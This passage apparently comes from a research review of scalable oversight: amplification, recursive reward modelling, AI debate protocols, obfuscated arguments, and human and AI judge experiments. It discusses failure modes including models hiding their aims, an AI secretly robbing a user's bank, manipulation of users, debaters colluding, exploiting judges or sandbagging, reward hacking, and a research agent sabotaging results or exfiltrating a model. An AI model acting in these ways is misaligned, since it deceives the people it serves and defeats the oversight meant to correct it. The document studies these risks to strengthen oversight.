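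Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he expects training to produce an imitator with hidden quirks that show up in unusual situations. A model with these quirks would then help train its successor. He also thinks a person of average intelligence could not build a much smarter person with the right values even in a thousand years, so the first model would already have to be dangerously intelligent.

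He also doubts that a system would remain deferential as it became smarter. He compares this to building a superintelligence that never stops believing 51 is prime but reasons well about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but training on examples of what people think it would say is unlikely to produce it.

Christiano replied that the method doesn't have to work the first time, because developers can test it on many small systems whose failures do little harm. He compared it to an encryption library. The first versions need many fixes, but once the library works, people can keep their messages secure against faster computers by choosing longer keys. He gave alignment more than a one in three chance of scaling this way, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90 per cent sure that it would not. The comparison works only if small systems fail in the same ways as large ones, and a model that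 becomes able to hide its aims would be an exception.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Wei Dai objects that splitting a task can prevent anyone from using the skill it requires. A good translator knows far more about a language than they can state as rules, and can use this knowledge only when reading whole sentences. If each assistant sees only a word or two, nobody in the tree translates well. Dai thinks the same is true of understanding what a user means and knowing how to keep them in control. Overseers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss ambiguity.

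Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to split tasks anyway, which would produce an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to something like the billion most common queries. He hopes the system could recover what it had lost from outside sources, including texts and human experts. Dai answers that the assistants in the tree would then contribute little that ordinary machine learning could not. The system would also face the same choice with the outside experts, between showing them long passages that might corrupt their judgement and showing them fragments too small for it to learn what it needed.

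Dai and Christiano also disagree about the consequences of such a loss. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI secretly breaks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano calls this incompetence, though it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had kept the theft secret to avoid being corrected. He expects a competent system to avoid such mistakes, and thinks the user could still correct a system that made one.

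### Security amplification

Christiano would show people only fragments of a message because some messages, such as those containing a false but compelling argument, might badly mislead an overseer. In a tree, one misled person can mislead everyone above them. Security amplification is meant to make such messages harder to find. The overseer asks assistants about the parts of a long message instead of reading it, and each assistant sees only a short piece.

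The goal is a system that behaves well with high probability on any inputs that are easy enough to produce. In a hypothetical best case, one message in a million misleads a person, and the amplified overseer fails only if two people are misled independently. One message in a trillion would then mislead the overseer, and another round of amplification would square that probability again. But one compelling argument might mislead everyone who saw it, and then adding people would not help.

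Short messages also give less protection than they seem to. The alignment researcher Joe Collman points out that a 280-character message only has to make the reader ask a question whose answer continues the persuasion.

Dai doubted that defenders could find every weakness before a slightly smarter attacker did, and expected some kinds of disaster that no human judge would recognise. Christiano wanted security only against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. He said he had a plausible approach but nothing close to a solution. He acknowledged that the approach could remove only weaknesses that came from the overseer, not new ones that arose when a model learned to imitate the overseer.

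### Whether HCH would do as it was told

Collman's main objection applies even if every imitation is perfect. HCH consists of people, and people with vast resources may decide that the assigned question isn't the one they should answer. He imagines that someone asks HCH for the capital of France, while the people in HCH know that replying "42" will save the world and any other reply will doom it. A good person would reply "42", so a faithful HCH would too. In a more realistic case, the people in HCH might see that another piece of information would do a thousand times more good than the one requested, and send that instead.

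HCH might also manipulate users for the users' own benefit. Manipulation would then no longer be a clear sign that training had failed, which would make it much harder to tell a good system from a bad one.

One writer hoped for a meek research assistant that would work on whatever people gave it and help them design something better. Collman replied that the argument for HCH's safety is that it does what the human would do. A system that stays on task when the human would not is no longer imitating the human, so its safety needs a separate argument.

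In his discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested a partial answer, which is that overseers should ask what they should do given their best guess about the user's values, rather than what would be best according to those values. An overseer who notices that a plan involves taking away the user's ability to stop it should reject that step. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer must do to be corrigible. The people in the tree would also have to keep following the instruction to overseers even when they thought they had a good reason not to.

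### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Jan Leike and co-authors proposed a related scheme in which a system learns from the ratings of a person helped by AI assistants. To train a system that writes novels, for example, developers could first train assistants to check the plot and summarise chapters. A person would use the assistants' reports to rate whole novels, and a reward model would learn from the ratings. If the person can't judge how well an assistant checks plots, developers would train that assistant in the same way, with simpler assistants to help them.

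In the book experiment, for example, people used summaries from the lower levels to help them rate those above. The system doesn't have to copy what an assisted person would write, so it could outperform that person at any task where good work is easier to recognise than to produce. But overoptimisation becomes a problem again, because the system could learn to exploit mistakes that the person and the assistants share.

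### People with an unreliable assistant

Amplification can work only if people judge better with an AI's help than without it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against expert knowledge.

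Participants chatted with a language model while answering either specialist exam questions or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

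The participants found ways to work around the model's mistakes. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, to see whether the model contradicted itself. Others asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who did very well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for people overseeing a system on questions that no one can answer. Participants sometimes accepted the model's false claims when these were worded confidently. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent, and even the group answers with the highest possible confidence were wrong 19 per cent of the time.

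### When help misleads

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to usefully help judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually but not always correct.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect at Google DeepMind. An AI with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate and was right 87.7 per cent of the time. When people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when those people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations.

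On these 280 sentences, seeing only the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had become better at the task with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

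A broader test found smaller benefits. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was wrong and the people's majority answer was right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Assigning each question to people or the model based on confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

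The researchers then focused on questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. But most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

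Xu and colleagues also tested a form of splitting in which the model divided each question, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and 18 on very hard academic questions, but did not rise on any of three sets of questions about detecting deception. Each figure is based on about 30 questions or fewer. The researchers think splitting failed on deception because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

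## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

An AI assistant that explains its verdict to a person can mislead them when the verdict is wrong. Debate adds another AI system with a reason to expose the mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. The idea came from trying to better understand amplification, in which a person has to think of useful subquestions. In debate, the AI systems choose which part of an argument to examine.

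### The debate game

In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, so whatever one gains the other loses. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

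Suppose someone asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut this, she loses. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater who switches to Hawaii loses, because they have given up on their own answer.

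The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither has to defend a falsehood, so both may give the same answer. A debater may also argue that nobody can settle the question within the limit, and the judge should reward that argument if it succeeds.

Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question about human judges and describe several ways it could fail. A judge who already believes something false may reject a premise that both debaters know to be true. Training could also go in circles if both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. They admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but if developers instead rewarded both systems for seeming honest, the two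 could collude on a consistent set of lies.

### What a limited judge can settle

To see how much debate might achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, H can settle only questions that are easy to answer. If one AI system supplies a piece of evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. If Bob may reply to Alice with a statement y, Alice wins when

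∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is something Alice can say about question q such that, for every reply Bob can give, H sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Examples include who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and how a deterministic simulation turns out after an enormous number of steps.

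One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, but there are 11. At each turn she has to split her count between the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 | 6 and 5 | 17–32 |
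| 17–32 | 6 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 | 3 and 2 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 | 0 and 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 | 0 and 0 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 27 is prime, 28 is not | Neither is prime | 27 |

The judge checks 27, finds that it is 3 × 9, and declares Bob the winner. Alice's counts for the two halves have to add up to her previous count, so she can move the error but can't get rid of it. Doubling the range adds only one row. For a range of about a billion numbers, the judge would do 30 additions and check one number.

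*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the amount of a debate a judge has to inspect can grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles that amount.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and revealed one pixel at a time to a judge, a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One program argued for the true digit, and the other tried to mislead the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar could win with any wrong digit.

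The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the table, Bob could always find the wrong half because he could count the primes himself. A real system may be sure that a much longer argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics problems. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and used words whose meaning they could change later. The paper also describes rules that dealt with many of these tricks. One was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answers to defend that part. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this rule extends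 debate to a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

The researchers had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that contain a fatal mistake. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, as Alice did, the honest one can only guess.

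If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. A correct argument of the same length would look almost the same to the judge, because one debater would still vouch for it, the other would still insist that it contained an error, and the steps the judge checked would be fine. The judge will therefore either accept false conclusions by trusting such arguments or reject true ones by distrusting them.

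Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the honest proof. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for the subclaim, use it to support their answer, and repeat. The debater ends up relying on many plausible claims, some of them false, without having to know which.

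Banning long arguments would also exclude many honest ones. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. To favour the honest side, judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step. An expert may also have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may verify arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but perhaps only arguments that are small compared with the computing power used in training. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification.

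### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to have one AI system write out all its reasoning in steps that a careful person could check, while a competing system looks for a wrong step. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the human judge then has to consider only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the reasoning is.

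"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Every sentence matters because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read whole contracts throughout training would be too expensive. With doubly-efficient debate, human raters would see only a few sentences per contract. The debaters also need to know how people would judge the other sentences, but they can predict this from what they have already learned.

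In a "doubly-efficient" debate, both the judge and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing time, not much more than it takes to solve the problem, and still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgements vary at random, the judge is guaranteed to accept a true claim with a probability above one half and a false claim with a probability below one half. The two probabilities differ by a fixed amount, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rare.

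Requiring a debater to write out its whole argument avoids obfuscated arguments, because a competent opponent can go through every step. But the whole argument may be very long. For a large change to a computer program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer through a short calculation, while the version that people could judge is far too long for it to produce. Splitting that version into parts and exploring only some of them would save work, but it would also allow obfuscated arguments again.

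Other theorists have asked whether a second debater is necessary. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors introduced competition because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful system do not hold when the calculation depends on human judgements that nobody has defined mathematically. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-system protocols for calculations that use such judgements. In both approaches, an algorithm runs the check and asks people for a few judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers what happens when a person runs the check and may do it incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often the person makes a mistake and how often a correctly performed check still passes a false claim, and users have to supply both rates.

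### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol brings splitting back and changes what the opponent has to do. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
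2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's later probabilities, or the person's final judgement, differ from Bob's earlier probabilities in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same number.

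Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If she uses the same trick again in the next round, the discrepancy falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding the mistake, even though Bob never finds it.

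But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true, and Alice would again gain very little. The protocol therefore can't reward every correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that arguments be stable, which they define with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk to the conclusion is at most 4 per cent, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each subclaim could add up to a 10 per cent risk.

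Under the main theorem, Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. If she is dishonest, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has keeps her average reward low, whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument for a true answer loses, so the protocol sacrifices usefulness for safety. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

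These guarantees can be weak in practice. The lower limit on an honest Alice's average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she splits the argument. If ρ is 4 and she splits it five times, this is 1/4,096 of a point, although the last round alone can be worth a full point. The limit on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. Also, the theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find one.

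An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Some researchers who discussed the work admired the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Nobody has yet shown how many of the arguments that matter, such as the case for a complicated engineering plan, are stable in the required sense.

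### Experiments up to 2024

Most early experiments gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for greater intelligence. The questions were often about long stories. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and describe the results as mixed.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and co-authors asked people questions about a story they could not read in full. Showing them short arguments for competing answers did not make them more accurate. The next year, Julian Michael and co-authors had human debaters read a story that was hidden from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive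 Proof* attributes many of the errors in consultancies to advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point that evidence out.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors replaced the human debaters with language models. The judges could not read the story. Without a debate, weaker models answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly and people answered 60 per cent. With a debate, these figures rose to 76 and 88 per cent. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, as we would expect if the assumption about lies is correct.

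The same year, Zachary Kenton and co-authors tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. Samuel Arnesen and co-authors then trained models to win debates about stories by having them debate copies of themselves. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but training a lone consultant to be persuasive did not make judges more accurate.

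The gains from debate were clearest when the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. A genuine quotation is easy to check and settles many disputes. When the debaters' advantage is better reasoning about facts that everyone can see, they may have nothing comparable to quote.

### Trials with newer models

Carro and colleagues tested human judges in debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model from late 2025, debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The study had 507 participants across all conditions.

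| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. The voting results come from regrouping individual judgements, not from separate trials. Discussion among the judges after the debate added almost nothing. Confident judges were more reliable. Those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they gave only about 28 per cent of the judgements.

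This is good evidence that debate can help people correct false beliefs about unfamiliar subjects, but the effect is modest. Guessing between the two options would have been right half the time, so a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time still gives a very noisy training signal. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

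Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. When the researchers gave them no particular beliefs, accuracy after debates rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, it fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate when the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief, which debate was supposed to correct.

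Adding more AI judges to a panel may not help. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to join the majority during discussion, and outnumbered judges abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Training would require far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them.

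None of these debaters was trained to win, and training could change the results in either direction. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wells and co-authors trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, Kenton and co-authors found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also tests debate as a way to assign training rewards, using a critic that argues about a proposed answer before a weak judge. It cites earlier evidence that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that larger models are also better critics.

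### Scaling laws for oversight

Debate has to keep working as AI systems improve. In 2025, Joshua Engels and co-authors measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. They rated players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent.

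The researchers then calculated how likely nested oversight was to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate did best at a given gap. However, success declined in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

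These figures come from games with clear winners and a mathematical model fitted to those games, so they don't predict how well a particular company's oversight would work. But they suggest that the gap between judge and debater matters a great deal. Matching the two debaters evenly keeps one from overpowering the other, but it doesn't make the judge stronger.

### Persuasive AI and the missing opponent

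A judge who is much weaker than the debaters may be easy to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the political issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the human persuaders did.

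The AI still outperformed the debaters after they had been coached with it, but it did no better than the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The effects on opinion faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

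In the most worrying result for debate, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A judge with this weakness could reward whichever debater made more claims.

However, each conversation in this study had only one persuader, with nobody to point out errors, so it measured how far an AI can move someone who hears one side. The result of a debate depends on whether the side defending the truth has an advantage when both sides are equally skilled. If AI makes lies and refutations more persuasive by the same amount, that advantage could stay the same, grow or disappear. The participants also discussed political positions, which had no correct answer to move towards.

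Making many claims can hurt a debater. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, exposing one false claim is enough to win, so a debater who makes 37 claims, roughly the AI average in the persuasion study, gives the opponent 37 chances to find one. But this deters false claims only if the judge follows the rule. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had refuted a weaker one. They also recommended short statements, partly to make the judge harder to manipulate, and the effect of the length and speed limits in the persuasion study seems to support that advice.

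The trial by Carro and colleagues comes closer to testing the question, since its judges heard a capable AI on each side and on average moved towards the truth. A stronger test would use debaters trained against human judges for a long time, because such training would reward them for whatever persuades people. Christiano's plan to have AI assistants warn evaluators about manipulation shares this difficulty with debate, because the warning has to be more convincing than the manipulation.

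### A safety case built on debate

In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and co-authors sketched how a company might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues training it after it starts work. The argument needs four claims to be true:

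1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the debate game is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

To establish the claim about skill, developers would need evidence that training had explored enough strategies. An agent could stop training from improving it by deliberately not trying its best arguments. A high win rate would not rule this out, because both debaters might be holding back in the same way.

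Most of the evidence in this field concerns the link between debaters' skill and their honesty. The theorems support this link for debates with suitable arguments and reliable human answers, but it can fail when debaters use obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and co-authors showing that systematic errors by judges could also let dishonest debaters win. Diverse juries might reduce that risk, but trials so far have tested them only on a small scale.

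Continued training is meant to keep the agent honest when its work changes. That requires the company to keep running debates on new tasks, with judges who can still evaluate them, and to notice a decline in honesty before it does serious damage.

Whether the setting can tolerate errors depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it runs thousands of experiments and falsifies a few results, other researchers may catch the errors when they try to build on those results. If it can copy the company's most capable model to an outside server, a single dishonest act could be a disaster, so an agent that is honest 99.9 per cent of the time would not be safe enough.
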